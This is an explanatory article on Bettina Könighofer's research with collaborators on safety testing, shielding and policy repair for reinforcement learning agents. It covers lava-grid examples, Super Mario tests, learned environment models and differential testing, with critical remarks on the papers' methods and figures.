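# Bettina Könighofer's work on safety testing of reinforcement learning agents

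## Why test a trained agent: shielding, verification and testing

Bettina Könighofer is a computer scientist at Graz University of Technology (TU Graz) in Austria, where she holds an assistant professorship covering formal methods and machine learning. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a written specification. On her TU Graz institute page, *Bettina Könighofer*, she says her main research question is how to prove correctness for systems "too complex to be formally verified". Her best-known work is on shielding, which blocks an agent's unsafe actions while it runs. A smaller part of her research, all of it with collaborators, is on testing, which means finding out before deployment whether an agent that learned by trial and error will do something unsafe.

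Four papers make up this line of work. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, by Martin Tappler, Filip Cano Córdoba, Bernhard Aichernig and Könighofer, appeared at the AI conference IJCAI in 2022. The other three appeared in 2024. *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, by Tappler, Andrea Pferscher, Aichernig and Könighofer, followed at the software engineering conference ICSE. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, by Tappler, Edi Muškardin, Aichernig and Könighofer, appeared at the testing conference ICST. *Test Where Decisions Matter*, by Stefan Pranger, Hana Chockler, Tappler and Könighofer, appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

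A fifth paper is on the same subject as these, though Könighofer is not an author. Tappler and Aichernig wrote "Differential Safety Testing of Deep RL Agents Enabled by Automata Learning" for the AISoLA 2023 conference. They are the only authors listed in TU Graz's *Publications of Group Aichernig* and in the table of contents on the bibliography site researchr. Könighofer was one of four chairs of the conference track in which the paper appeared.

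### A robot beside lava

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and learns to maximize its total reward. The result is a policy, a rule that selects an action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network selects the action. Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each step, and a function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s.

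In a simple example, a robot has to cross a small grid from west to east. Row A, along the north wall, is ordinary floor and holds the start and the goal. Row B, just south of it, is also floor. Row C is ice that slopes south, so whatever the robot does there, it slides into row D, which is lava. The floor is slightly slippery, so a move north, east or west works with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot skids one square south. A move south always works. The squares are the states of the MDP, the four directions are the actions, and a policy specifies which direction to move from each square.

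In their IJCAI paper, Tappler and colleagues classify the states of such a process by how close they are to danger. Reaching an unsafe state, which on the grid is the lava, violates safety and ends the episode. A state is bad if every policy from it reaches an unsafe state with probability 1. The ice is bad even though a robot on it has not yet reached the lava. A boundary state is not bad, but at least one action in it has a nonzero chance of leading to a bad state. Row B consists of boundary states, but row A does not, because a single skid from there only takes the robot to row B.

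| Squares | Kind of state | Lowest achievable risk of lava within three moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row A, floor | neither bad nor boundary | 0.01 |
| Row B, floor | boundary | 0.1 |
| Row C, ice | bad | 1 |
| Row D, lava | unsafe | already there |

The values in the last column are for a robot that always makes the best possible move. From row B, it heads north and skids onto the ice one time in ten, while from row A it would have to skid twice in a row to reach the ice. A trained policy may do much worse. For example, it might have learned to walk east along row B. The three approaches below deal with that possibility in different ways.

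### Verification and shielding

The most demanding approach is formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that the trained policy network meets a safety specification such as "never enter the lava". For anything that unfolds over several steps, the proof also requires a model of the environment. A successful proof covers every case in the model, including those that nobody would have thought to test.

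Tappler and colleagues wrote in 2022 that existing methods could not yet verify neural networks of industrial size. Two years later, Pranger and colleagues still called scalability the most significant challenge in verifying learned policies. In *Trusted Reinforcement Learning*, an invited talk in Paris, Könighofer (2023) showed a slide describing a situation in which verification is inconclusive and the system is too complicated, "but we need to have absolute certainty".

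A shield is a component, computed from a model and a safety specification, that blocks or replaces an agent's unsafe actions at run time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018), which Könighofer co-wrote, applied the idea to learning agents, with a shield that corrects an action only if it would violate the specification. The network can stay a black box because the shield checks each action individually and doesn't require a proof about the network.

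Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe two ways of computing a shield. The strict version treats the environment as an opponent. It starts with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adds any state where, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond with a move into the set. They call the states in this set "dangerous", and the shield permits only actions that are certain to avoid them. The guarantee is absolute, and the computation takes time linear in the size of the game graph.

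Assuming the worst case can also make shielding impossible. On the lava grid, an opponent who controls the skids can push the robot from row B onto the ice whatever the robot does, so row B is dangerous, though not bad, because a skid is unlikely. The same opponent can push the robot from row A into row B. Every square before the goal is then dangerous, so no shield exists.

The second version uses probabilities. An action's risk is the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps after it, and the action is safe if that risk is at most a threshold ε. With h = 3 and ε = 0.05, the shield lets the robot in row A go east (risk 0.01) but not south (risk 0.1). In row B even the best move has a risk of 0.1, so the shield would block every move and the designer has to add a fallback, such as permitting only the safest action. In the Paris talk, Könighofer also listed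 a relative threshold, which blocks an action if its chance of staying safe is below a fixed fraction λ of the best action's chance. With λ = 0.95, the robot in row B may go north (0.9) but not east (0.81).

A probabilistic shield can let an agent exceed the total risk its specification allows. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, an agent chooses at each of four steps between a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. The specification allows a total risk of 10%, so the agent can take the risky action only once. But the shield accounts only for future risk, so it allows the risky action at every step because the agent could still choose only harmless actions afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action all four times runs a risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34%. Stricter schemes also account for past risk, but they tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

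Shields have done well in simulation. In one of the article's demonstrations, a drone delivers packages while a second drone, modeled as an adversary, tries to hit it. The shielded agent never violated safety and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded one took. In the other, wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course, and the shields looked 20 steps ahead with the threshold ε set to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Lower thresholds meant fewer crashes during training. The two shields that allowed some risk also led to faster learning and higher reward than either no shield or the zero-risk shield, which made the drone take the long way around a building.

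All of this depends on the model. If the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the agent out of it, and a shield against collisions cannot ensure that a vision system recognises the obstacle. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

The IJCAI paper's argument for testing starts from this dependence. It says that shields typically need "a complete and faithful model of the environment dynamics", which is often missing. Könighofer co-wrote both works it cites as examples, so the argument comes from people who have worked on shielding themselves. The criticism is fair but not decisive. A shield's model can leave out whatever doesn't affect safety, such as the drone's destination, so it is often much smaller than a full simulation. Where part of the environment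 is unknown, it may be possible to learn the model, which is the aim of *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022), also co-written by Könighofer. The shield's guarantee then depends on how accurate the learned model is.

### What testing asks for, and why it is hard

Testing requires much less. The IJCAI method needs an environment that testers can run, usually a simulator, and a verdict on whether each run completed the task, completed part of it, or violated safety. It doesn't need transition probabilities or access to the exact state, so it also works when the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

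Testing gives less assurance than shielding or verification. A failed test gives developers a concrete unsafe run to replay and study, but a passed test gives little information about situations nobody tried. Pranger and colleagues argue that earlier test methods for learned agents give no safety assurance when tests pass because they lack a proper notion of coverage. Their own method does derive formal guarantees from tests, but it needs an MDP of the environment.

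Software testing methods can't be reused unchanged on trained agents for several reasons, one of which is chance. A conventional program normally does the same thing when given the same input, but the robot in row B can make the same move twice and land on the floor once and on the ice once. If it heads north, it avoids the ice 90% of the time, so ten trials in a row will all pass about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The agent can also behave randomly, for example when it breaks ties between actions. Tappler and colleagues therefore ran every test case several times and reported averages.

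Most agents also have too many states to test them all. A tester could try every square of a lava grid with sixteen squares. But Baustädter (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a TU Graz article about Könighofer's group, describes a drone that learns to fly a small, clearly defined course, where the controller already faces billions of possible states. Testers therefore have to choose which states to test. For ordinary code, they can measure which lines a set of tests has executed. The nearest equivalent for a neural network is neuron coverage, roughly the share of its neurons that the tests activate, but the IJCAI paper notes that other researchers have questioned whether that measure is adequate. The paper's own criteria come from an older practice in software testing, which is to look for faults at the boundaries between kinds of input. This is why it uses boundary states, which a search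 of the environment can locate without a model.

A third difficulty is interpreting the result, because there is no right answer to check it against, as there is for a sorting routine. When the robot slides into the lava from row B, the policy may be at fault, or it may have made the best move available and been unlucky, since even an optimal policy fails there one time in ten. Ideally, the tester would compare the agent's policy with the optimal one, but if that were available there would be little need to train an agent. The IJCAI paper instead compares the agent with a varied set of good solutions produced by fuzzing, the repeated mutation and recombination of existing inputs.

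When a reinforcement learning agent fails a test, the common procedure, as Tappler and colleagues describe it in the ICSE paper, is to adjust the reward or the training settings and start training again. They compare this to rewriting a program from scratch every time a test fails, instead of fixing the bug. Published figures for training cost usually leave out these restarts. Tappler and colleagues propose repairing the existing policy near the states where it failed.

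### Testing and shielding in Könighofer's own account

In the Paris talk, Könighofer presented testing and policy repair as one of five strands of work towards trustworthy AI, alongside shielding for safety, shielding for fairness and performance, analysing whether an agent caused harm intentionally, and learning environment models. She covered shielding first and presented it as guaranteeing correctness. She described testing as part of a development cycle in which developers train the agent, test it, repair the policy and test again. A shield overrides a bad decision each time the agent tries to make it, without requiring a change to the policy, while a test exposes the decision early enough for someone to change the policy.

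Her more recent public statements are mostly about shields, and neither of the two cited here mentions testing. She told Baustädter in April 2026 that the advantage of a shield is that "the entire system does not have to be verified". Two months later the Austrian Science Fund gave her one of its ASTRA awards, worth one million euros over five years, for a project on shields that also explain an AI system's decisions. In the press release from TU Graz (2026), she says her group picks out the aspects that matter and enforces defined rules for them before anything happens, rather than trying to understand a network with millions of parameters as a whole.

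The Paris talk ended with what the strands have in common. According to its last slide, formal methods are great for learned systems "if you have a nice model", which can be used first for testing robust performance and safety, then for monitoring and enforcement. This reliance on a model fits the later papers better than the first. The IJCAI method of 2022 needs only a simulator, while the ICST paper learns a model from recorded runs and the NeurIPS paper assumes a complete MDP, much as a shield does.

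## Search-based testing and policy repair

A tester has to find unsafe states before testing how an agent behaves near them. In the IJCAI paper, Tappler and colleagues do this with a depth-first search that solves the task without involving the agent. The search follows one sequence of actions until it reaches an unsafe state or a state it has already visited, then backs up to the last state with an untried action and continues from there. It stops once a path reaches the goal. This path is the reference trace, and it doesn't have to be a good solution. The states on it where the search backed out of a failed branch become the boundary states for testing.

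Suppose the search on the lava grid always tries south first, then east, then north. From the start it moves south into row B, then south again onto the ice and into the lava. It backs up to row B, moves one square east, tries south and ends up in the lava again. This continues until it reaches the east end of row B, where a move north takes it to the goal. The reference trace runs along all of row B, and all four squares in the row are boundary states.

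If the search tried east first, it would most likely go straight along row A to the goal without backing up. It would record no boundary states, leaving nothing to test. So the tests depend on the order in which the search tries actions, and they cover danger only along the route it found.

Because the environment is random, the search repeats each action several times in each state. Tappler and colleagues set the number of repetitions with the formula

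rep(c, p) = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p),

where p is the smallest nonzero transition probability in the environment and c is the desired confidence. The reasoning is that n tries all miss an outcome of probability p with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which should be at most 1 − c. For c = 0.9 and p = 0.1 the formula gives 21.9, so 22 tries.

They write that this ensures observing all possible states with probability at least c, but that claim is too strong. If an action has ten equally likely outcomes, 22 tries give a 90% chance of seeing any particular one, but only about a 30% chance of seeing all ten. It takes 44 tries to raise the chance of seeing all ten to 90%. These figures are for a single action in a single state, and the search has to get through many. A tester without a model also has to guess p.

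### From trace to test suite

A test replays the actions of the reference trace up to a chosen point and then lets the agent act for a fixed number of steps. If the agent reaches an unsafe state within those steps, the test fails. Otherwise it passes. The result for each test is the share of its repeated runs that fail. Tappler and colleagues define three test suites:

- The simple suite has one test per boundary state, which starts the agent exactly there.
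- The interval suite adds starting points on the reference trace a few steps before and after each boundary state. With an interval size of 2, each boundary state gets five tests.
- The action-coverage suite stops k steps before each boundary state and runs every possible sequence of k actions before the agent takes over. With four actions and k = 2, that makes 16 tests per boundary state.

Tests in the simple and interval suites stay on the reference trace to avoid bad states, where the tester learns nothing about the agent from a failure. Tests in the action-coverage suite can leave the trace and reach such states. On the lava grid with k = 1, one of the four tests for the second square of row B pushes the robot south onto the ice, where every policy fails. Tappler and colleagues discard a test only if replaying it consistently ends the episode, and a robot on the ice is still one step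 from the end. The test is therefore valid by their definitions and the agent fails it, so failure rates from this suite may overstate the agent's faults.

For performance tests, they use fuzzed solutions, called fuzz traces. A genetic algorithm starts from the reference trace and repeatedly inserts, removes, changes or appends actions, or joins the beginning of one trace to the end of another. It favours traces that earn high reward and visit new states, and it keeps the fittest trace of each generation. (The printed formula for new states has its set difference backwards, so it counts states that earlier generations visited and this trace did not. From the text, they clearly mean the opposite.) A performance test replays the first part of a fuzz trace, lets the agent finish the episode, and compares the agent's reward with the fuzz trace's reward.

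### Results on Super Mario Bros.

Tappler and colleagues tried the method on agents trained with code from a public tutorial to play the first level of Super Mario Bros. from screen images. Losing a life counted as the unsafe event. One agent could only run fast and jump to the right, another could also run slowly and go left, and a third had the largest set of actions, which included pressing up and down. Each trained for 80,000 episodes, twice as long as the tutorial suggests. Each test ran 10 times, with the agent in control for 40 steps.

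Every suite found safety violations in every agent. On the simple suite, the agent with the largest action set failed about 38% of the time and the two-move agent failed 10% of the time. The interval suite exposed failures at two boundary states where the simple suite had found none. Agents did considerably worse on the game's second level, which has more dangerous spots. Even the two-move agent failed almost every run at several of them. The search took minutes and the fuzzing took hours on a laptop, while training took several days on a cluster.

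The comparison between agents may favor the two-move agent, because the search used only those two moves and the reference trace therefore leads to positions that a two-move player would naturally reach. Each test was also run only ten times, and in one experiment the simple suite caught a failure that the interval suite missed, although the interval suite contains the same test.

They also checked whether high reward implies safety. Across all agents, suites and four stages of training, the correlation between failure rate and reward was −0.7. This is partly because losing a life reduces reward and ends the episode. The pattern did not always hold. After 20,000 episodes, for example, the safest agent earned the least reward. A second reward scheme, which gave losing a life more weight relative to the other rewards, was meant to make agents more careful but, with one exception, made them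 less safe.

### Would the agent get there by itself?

The 38% is an average over situations that the search chose, some of which the agent might never reach, so it doesn't estimate how often Mario would die in an ordinary game. Tappler and colleagues argue that a safe agent should not violate safety "regardless of the situation it faces". This is reasonable where chance or other actors can push the agent off its usual path. A robot that always walks east along row A still skids into row B on one move in ten, so how it behaves there matters.

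Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, searched for failures in the agent's own behaviour instead. Their method, STARLA, uses a genetic algorithm to recombine recorded episodes of the agent. It splices two episodes only at states that the agent values almost identically, and a classifier estimates which of the new episodes are likely to fail. Finally, STARLA runs the episodes judged most likely to fail to check whether the agent really behaves that way. On Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, it found 2,367 faulty episodes on average, against 1,789 for random testing with the same budget. On Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, it found 466 against 390. However, these agents were easy to make fail, and random testing already did so in about a third of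 the Cart-Pole episodes.

The IJCAI method has an advantage here because its tests come from the environment, so any agent for the same task can take them. The reference trace also shows that each test in the simple suite is solvable, since it continues from the boundary state to the goal. Many test generators can't guarantee that their tests are solvable. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Betten, Mazouni and colleagues used MDPFuzz, a fuzzer that mutates starting states, to make a trained policy fail in four small Atari-style games. They then gave the failed tests to a group of other strong policies. In one game, 89% of these tests were passed by at least one policy, but in another only 38% were, and Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the rest are impossible. Their method keeps only tests that some policies pass and many fail, and spreads them over different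 kinds of situation. Policies not used in the selection failed MDPFuzz tests filtered this way between 5 and 17 percentage points more often than tests chosen with a single policy.

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) uses human judgement to find hard situations. It argues that reward is a poor guide to the failures of a well-trained agent because reward is high almost everywhere. In Cart-Pole, for example, every successful test earns the same reward. The method first tests the settings that a human judges hardest, such as a high initial speed, and spreads the remaining tests evenly. Lin, Meng and Zheng tried it on agents that failed fewer than 250 of 100,000 random tests. On Cart-Pole, it needed 63 tests on average to find the first failure, compared with 492 for random testing and more than 2,000 for each of two guided fuzzers. On Mountain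 Car, however, it needed 444 tests and MDPFuzz needed 96. The idea is similar to that of boundary states, except that a person identifies the dangerous situations.

Random testing also did surprisingly well in a larger comparison. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave five fuzzing methods and random testing 12 hours each on three tasks. They counted a crash only if a second, more reliable agent could complete the task from the same start. On Mountain Car and a simulated two-legged robot, random testing found more crashes than every fuzzer except MDPFuzz, which found 11,945 on the robot to random testing's 8,026. On the hardest task, driving in a simulated city, three fuzzers beat random testing. The methods found crashes from almost entirely different starting points, so finding none with one method is weak evidence that another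 would find none.

The IJCAI method was not among the five, and Tappler and colleagues did not compare their suites with random starting points. Their experiments show that boundary states expose real failures, but not that the search finds more failures than random testing would with the same effort.

### Repairing the policy

A failed test shows where a policy goes wrong, but not what the agent should have done. For that, the ICSE paper by Tappler and colleagues turns to the fuzz traces, many of which get past the same spot safely. The repair loop has four steps:

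1. Test the agent at the boundary states and note where it fails. The tests now replace 1% of the agent's actions with random ones, so they also reach nearby states.
2. Go through the successful fuzz traces and collect every step that lies near a failed state. In Mario, "near" means within the horizontal distance that the agent typically covers during one test.
3. Retrain the existing network on a mix of these safe steps and the agent's own recent experience. The share of safe steps rises gradually from zero to one half, so that the training data don't change abruptly. The agent then plays another 5,000 episodes and continues to learn from both sources.
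4. Test again. If there are new failures, add them to the old ones and repeat.

Tappler and colleagues compared repair with extended training, in which the same agent trained for another 15,000 episodes, and ran each variant five times. The fuzzing and two rounds of repair also used 15,000 episodes in total.

On level 3 of Mario, which is full of pits, the original agent played badly, and extended training did not improve its play or its safety. After one round of repair, it passed nearly all the safety tests but still earned little reward. It was dying at a point that none of the 31 tests covered. Tappler and colleagues located this point from the episode lengths, added safe steps from around it, and changed two training settings to allow a larger change to the policy. After the second round, the reward was high and the failure rate stayed low.

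On level 4, the original agent already earned a good reward, so only its safety needed fixing. The first round of repair mostly fixed the failed tests, but it changed the policy so much that the agent began to fail others and became less safe overall. The second round fixed most of these problems, leaving one test that still failed in three of the five runs. Extended training also reduced safety on this level, so this risk is not specific to repair.

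The third repair experiment used a grid of three rooms with doors and lava. The paper's text gives a failure rate of 0.16 over 5,000 tests before repair and a mean of 0.0062 after it, a reduction of 96%. But the axis of the accompanying bar chart ends at 0.03, too low to show a rate of 0.16. The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point. If the original rate was 0.016, repair removed about 61% of the failures, which is still a clear improvement. The raw results are public and should show which figure is right.

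### Grading a repair on its own tests

The level 3 result points to a weakness in how the ICSE paper measures success. The paper uses the same tests to guide the repair and to evaluate it, so an agent can improve on them without becoming safer elsewhere. The low reward revealed the problem on level 3 because it didn't depend on the test suite. A fault that barely reduced the reward could have gone unnoticed.

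In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues test the policy at regular intervals during training and use the states where it does badly as extra starting points. They find these states without knowing the best possible result by comparing each state with a harder version of it. If the policy earns less from the easier state in every run, it has a bug in that state. In six simulated tasks, they report two clearly positive results, two mildly positive and two mixed. They warn that training can overfit to the bug states when a task has few of them. One weakness of the evaluation is that they counted bugs in the same pool of states that supplied the extra starting points.

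Kang and colleagues tested for this directly. They retrained the two-legged robot's policy on crashes found by one method and then looked for new crashes with each of the others. When retested with the fuzzer that had supplied its training crashes, the most improved policy had 41.5% fewer crashes than before, but it had 31% more under MDPFuzz. The policy got worse in 12 of the 30 combinations in which one method supplied the crashes and a different one tested the result. Retraining on crashes from one fuzzer, SeqDivFuzz, improved the policy under every method, by 2% to 80%, so the problem is not inevitable.

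These numbers don't apply directly to the ICSE repair. Kang and colleagues replayed crashes to the network, while Tappler and colleagues show the network safe ways past the danger and then let the agent practise, which seems more likely to generalise. A fair check would test the repaired Mario agents on boundary states from a reference trace that was not used in the repair.

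## Differential testing with learned environment models

The search behind the IJCAI tests backtracks whenever it reaches a state it has already visited. That works on a grid, but not when a state consists of real numbers such as positions and speeds, because the exact same values almost never recur. Without a list of states to check against, a tester can't say which situations the tests have covered. Neuron coverage is a doubtful substitute. Tappler and Lorber's *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL* cites studies in which increasing it didn't necessarily help and may even have done harm.

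In *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, Tappler, Muškardin, Aichernig and Könighofer learn a small model of the environment from recorded runs. They group similar states into clusters, so that a test covers a cluster instead of a single state. A 2023 preprint introduced the model-learning method as CASTLE, and the ICST version added the tests. Muškardin's 2024 doctoral thesis at TU Graz, *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, describes both in a chapter based on the ICST paper.

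Testers also still have no correct answer to check a test result against. Differential testing, an established technique for ordinary software, avoids this problem by running two systems on the same tests and looking for differences. Here the systems are two agents trained for the same task. If one crashes far more often than the other from the same situation, its policy is the likely cause, but if both crash nine times in ten, the situation may be hopeless. The ICST method compares how often the agents fail because two good agents may choose different actions. Muškardin notes that this departs from the usual form of differential testing, which compares individual outputs. Tappler and Aichernig also combined differential testing with automata learning in their AISoLA 2023 paper on differential safety testing.

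### Learning a model from recorded runs

Automata learning infers a finite-state model of a system from observed sequences of its inputs and outputs. Here the inputs are the agent's actions and the outputs are the states that follow. Learning starts from recordings of an existing agent, which doesn't have to perform well but must reach the goal in some runs.

In Mountain Car, for example, a car starts near the bottom of a valley, at a position between −0.6 and −0.4, and has 200 steps to reach position 0.5 on the hill. At each step it can accelerate left, accelerate right or do nothing. Its state consists of two real numbers, position and velocity.

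Other tasks have more numbers per state, six in Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum) and eight in Lunar Lander (landing a rocket), so the next step is to reduce them. Linear discriminant analysis does this automatically by finding the combinations of numbers that best predict which action the recorded agent takes. Alternatively, a person constructs a few features by hand and checks that a small decision tree predicts the agent's actions from them about as well as from the full state. Both methods keep the information that influenced the recorded agent's choices. This is a risk for testing because, if the agent overlooks a danger, its actions don't depend on that danger, and the reduction may discard the information a tester needs.

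Mountain Car doesn't need this step, so its states go straight to the k-means algorithm, which places k centres among them and assigns each state to the nearest one. With k = 16, each cluster covers a patch of similar positions and velocities. Every recorded run becomes a sequence of cluster labels and actions. One run might start with the label "init", continue with left, cluster 1, right, cluster 1, and end with right, cluster 15 and the extra label "goal". A run that uses up its 200 steps ends with the label "bad" instead.

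The IOAlergia algorithm turns these sequences into an MDP. It first arranges them in a tree, where runs share a branch as long as their labels and actions agree, and counts the runs along each branch. Dividing the counts gives probabilities, so the tree is already an MDP, but it contains only the recorded histories. To generalise, IOAlergia merges nodes whose recorded futures are similar. Suppose two histories end in the same cluster, and accelerating right from there led to the next cluster in 50 of 100 runs after the first history and 48 of 100 after the second. If the rest of their futures also match, the two nodes become one state. If the second count were 5 in 100, the difference would be too large under a statistical test, and the nodes would stay separate.

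The model can therefore have more states than clusters. For Mountain Car with 16 clusters, IOAlergia usually produces 28 to 52 states. A cluster may include cars with just enough momentum to reach the top and others that will roll back, and the history can help tell them apart.

The first model reflects only what the recorded agent did. To improve it, the method uses probabilistic model checking to find the policy with the highest probability of reaching the goal in the model. It runs this policy in the real environment, adds the new runs to the recordings and learns the model again. Because the real environment sometimes moves to a cluster that the model didn't predict, the method tracks up to four possible model states at a time. It gives more weight to states whose cluster centres are close to the real state, and uses these weights to draw its next action.

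### How well the models work

Tappler, Muškardin, Aichernig and Könighofer tried this on four standard control tasks. For each task they recorded 2,500 runs of a trained agent from a public library, then added 50 new runs in each of 25 rounds of relearning (15 for Cartpole). The table, from Muškardin, gives averages over five repetitions.

| Task and features | States in the recordings | States in the learned model | Goal reached |
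| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acrobot, hand-made | 210,000 | 472 | 42% |
| Acrobot, automatic | 210,000 | 482 | 4% |
| Lunar Lander, hand-made | 560,000 | 1,122 | 81% |
| Lunar Lander, automatic | 560,000 | 1,100 | 35% |
| Mountain Car, full state | 300,000 | 363 | 42% |
| Cartpole, full state | 500,000 | 213 | 88% |

The last column shows how often a policy computed from the model succeeded in the real environment. For Acrobot, success meant swinging the pendulum up within 100 steps. The success rates rose to 82% and 35% when the limit was raised to 130 steps.

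The Mountain Car figure probably refers to a stricter target than reaching the hilltop in time. The car loses one point per step, and the policy scored −136 on average. If 58% of the runs had timed out at −200, the successful ones would have averaged only about 48 steps, while the trained agent needed about 110. Muškardin also writes that the policies complete the task quite consistently.

In Lunar Lander, the policy from hand-made features earned more reward than two of three deep reinforcement learning agents. When a policy from either model failed to land, it usually hovered near the landing site instead of crashing. Constructing the features took a few hours of manual work across the case studies. More clusters generally gave better policies but made the learning slower. (The preprint of *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* lists 512 clusters for Lunar Lander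 and the thesis lists 1,024. The later tests include a cluster numbered 970, which fits the thesis.)

The whole process took 60 to 90 minutes per experiment on a laptop. For Mountain Car, it used about 490,000 steps in the environment, half as many as were used to train the agent it was compared with. The recordings come from an already trained agent, so these steps are in addition to those used to train that agent.

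### Bringing two agents to the same situation

A learned model has hundreds of states, so the tester has to decide where to test. Muškardin describes a measure of importance based on the agent's own estimates. Some agents, including those trained with the DQN algorithm, learn a function Q(s, a) that estimates the future reward from taking action a in state s. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst action:

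I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

On the lava grid, the squares in row B would have a large gap for a well-trained agent, because a move south ends in the lava and a move north usually doesn't. A cluster's importance is the sum of the gaps over all the states the agent visits there in 1,000 episodes, so a cluster can rank high because choices there matter a lot or because the agent is often there. The tests use the ten clusters with the highest totals.

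For each of these clusters, the method relearns the model for up to six rounds of 100 episodes, with the cluster as the goal. This produces a policy that steers the lander or cart into the cluster. One of the two agents then takes over and plays until the episode ends. It passes if it completes the task and fails if it crashes, drops the pole or, in Lunar Lander, runs out of time. Runs that miss the cluster don't count. The agents take turns, so both face the same distribution of starting states, though not the exact same states.

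Fisher's exact test then compares their failure rates. It calculates how likely a difference at least this large would be if both agents really failed equally often. Testing stops when this probability falls below 0.05 or after 8,000 runs.

Muškardin reports results for two pairs of publicly available agents. In each pair, one agent was trained with the DQN algorithm and the other with PPO. In Lunar Lander their average rewards were nearly equal, 280 for DQN and 283 for PPO. Yet their failure rates differed significantly in eight of the ten clusters, and PPO failed more often in all eight despite its slightly higher reward. In Cartpole both agents had a perfect score of 200 in ordinary play, but their failure rates differed significantly in six of the ten clusters, and DQN failed more often in all six. The thesis shows the failure rates in bar charts without giving the size of each gap. The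 charts' scales go up to 0.4 for Lunar Lander and 0.92 for Cartpole, so some failures were frequent.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the 0.05 threshold suggests. According to the published pseudocode, the test is repeated after every run that counts, which gives random fluctuations more chances to cross the threshold. Two equally good agents would therefore get a "significant" result in well over 5% of clusters. Stopping at the first significant result also tends to exaggerate the gap between the agents. But false alarms should favor each agent about equally often. The chance that eight false alarms would all favor the same agent is below 1%, and for six it is about 3%. The overall finding that one agent in each pair is less reliable is therefore more convincing than the result for any single cluster.

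As with the Mario tests, the agents might never get into the situations where they failed. Muškardin answers that the clusters come from states that agents reached in simulation, and that each agent reaches them on its own. This only partly resolves the problem, because a cluster covers a range of states, and the steering policy can enter it at a speed or angle that the agent itself would never have there. Importance is also calculated from the DQN agent alone, which could have biased the comparison, although DQN did better in one task and worse in the other.

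### Finding a better yardstick

Comparing two agents doesn't reveal faults they share, and agents that learned from the same reward in the same simulator may well share some. The comparison also doesn't show that the better agent is acceptable. If one lander crashes in 30% of runs and the other in 10%, the second is safer but still crashes too often.

Clustering can also group safe and dangerous states together. On the lava grid, a cluster might contain squares from row B and the ice in row C. Every agent that starts on the ice fails, so the cluster's failure rate would make both agents look worse than they are. The comparison would still be fair, but a real difference between them in row B would be harder to detect. A rare danger could also go unnoticed in a large, mostly harmless cluster. The method also needs a fixed set of discrete actions, so it can't test an agent that sets a robot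 arm's force on a continuous scale.

A planner can replace the second agent. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025) do this in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* with a tool called AIProbe, which separates faults in the agent from impossible tasks. AIProbe generates varied environments by dividing the range of each setting into equal intervals and sampling from all of them. In a lava world, for example, it varies the size of the grid, the number and position of lava squares, and the start and goal. A search that doesn't use the agent's policy then tries sequences of actions in the simulator. If it finds a safe route where the agent failed, the agent is at fault. If it finds none, AIProbe attributes the failure to the environment.

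A route found by AIProbe's search is close to the reference trace in the IJCAI paper, which also shows that the task could be completed. Because the search has a depth limit, failing to find a route doesn't prove that the task is impossible. AIProbe also assumes that each action has a fixed result. On a slippery floor, the search could find a route that succeeds only by luck, which would make an unavoidable accident look like the agent's mistake. Mehta and colleagues report that, in five domains, AIProbe found more errors, and more distinct ones, than earlier methods.

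He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, obtain the second agent from the tests themselves. Their tool, Delta, first runs an existing fuzzer to look for crashes and records everything the tested agent does. It then trains a "challenger" only on these records, without further access to the environment, and lets both agents play from the same starting states. Whenever the challenger earns more reward, Delta reports an optimality bug, meaning that the tested agent could have done better.

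Across five simulated tasks, Delta found an average of 2,518 such bugs per task, about 50% more than the baseline methods. The required margin was zero in all the experiments, so even the smallest shortfall in reward counted as a bug, whether or not it was a safety failure. He and colleagues also argue that if the challenger can't do better, the agent must be close to optimal, but that doesn't follow, since the challenger may be weak or the records may contain no example of the better strategy. Like AIProbe, Delta assumes an environment without chance. The ICST method allows for chance by comparing failure rates over many runs, which is an advantage for tasks such as Lunar Lander, where each episode starts with a random push.

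Learned MDPs can also supply the model that a shield needs. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler and colleagues start with a single-state model and a shield that allows every action. The agent explores, IOAlergia learns an MDP from its runs, and a new shield computed from that MDP restricts the next round of exploration. The model includes only safety-relevant information, which a designer-supplied function extracts from each state. In simulated slippery grids, the shields prevented many safety violations during training. They helped most where the path ran close to pits and where the safety model was much smaller than the full environment. The early rounds remain dangerous because the shield can't block a hazard until the recorded runs include it.

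## Testing the states where decisions matter most

With a complete MDP of the environment, a tester can work out how much each decision matters before looking at the agent. In the NeurIPS paper, Pranger and colleagues use this to test the agent first in the states where a wrong action would do the most damage. Unlike black-box search and fuzzing, their method, called importance-driven testing, can prove that the agent is safe if the model is correct.

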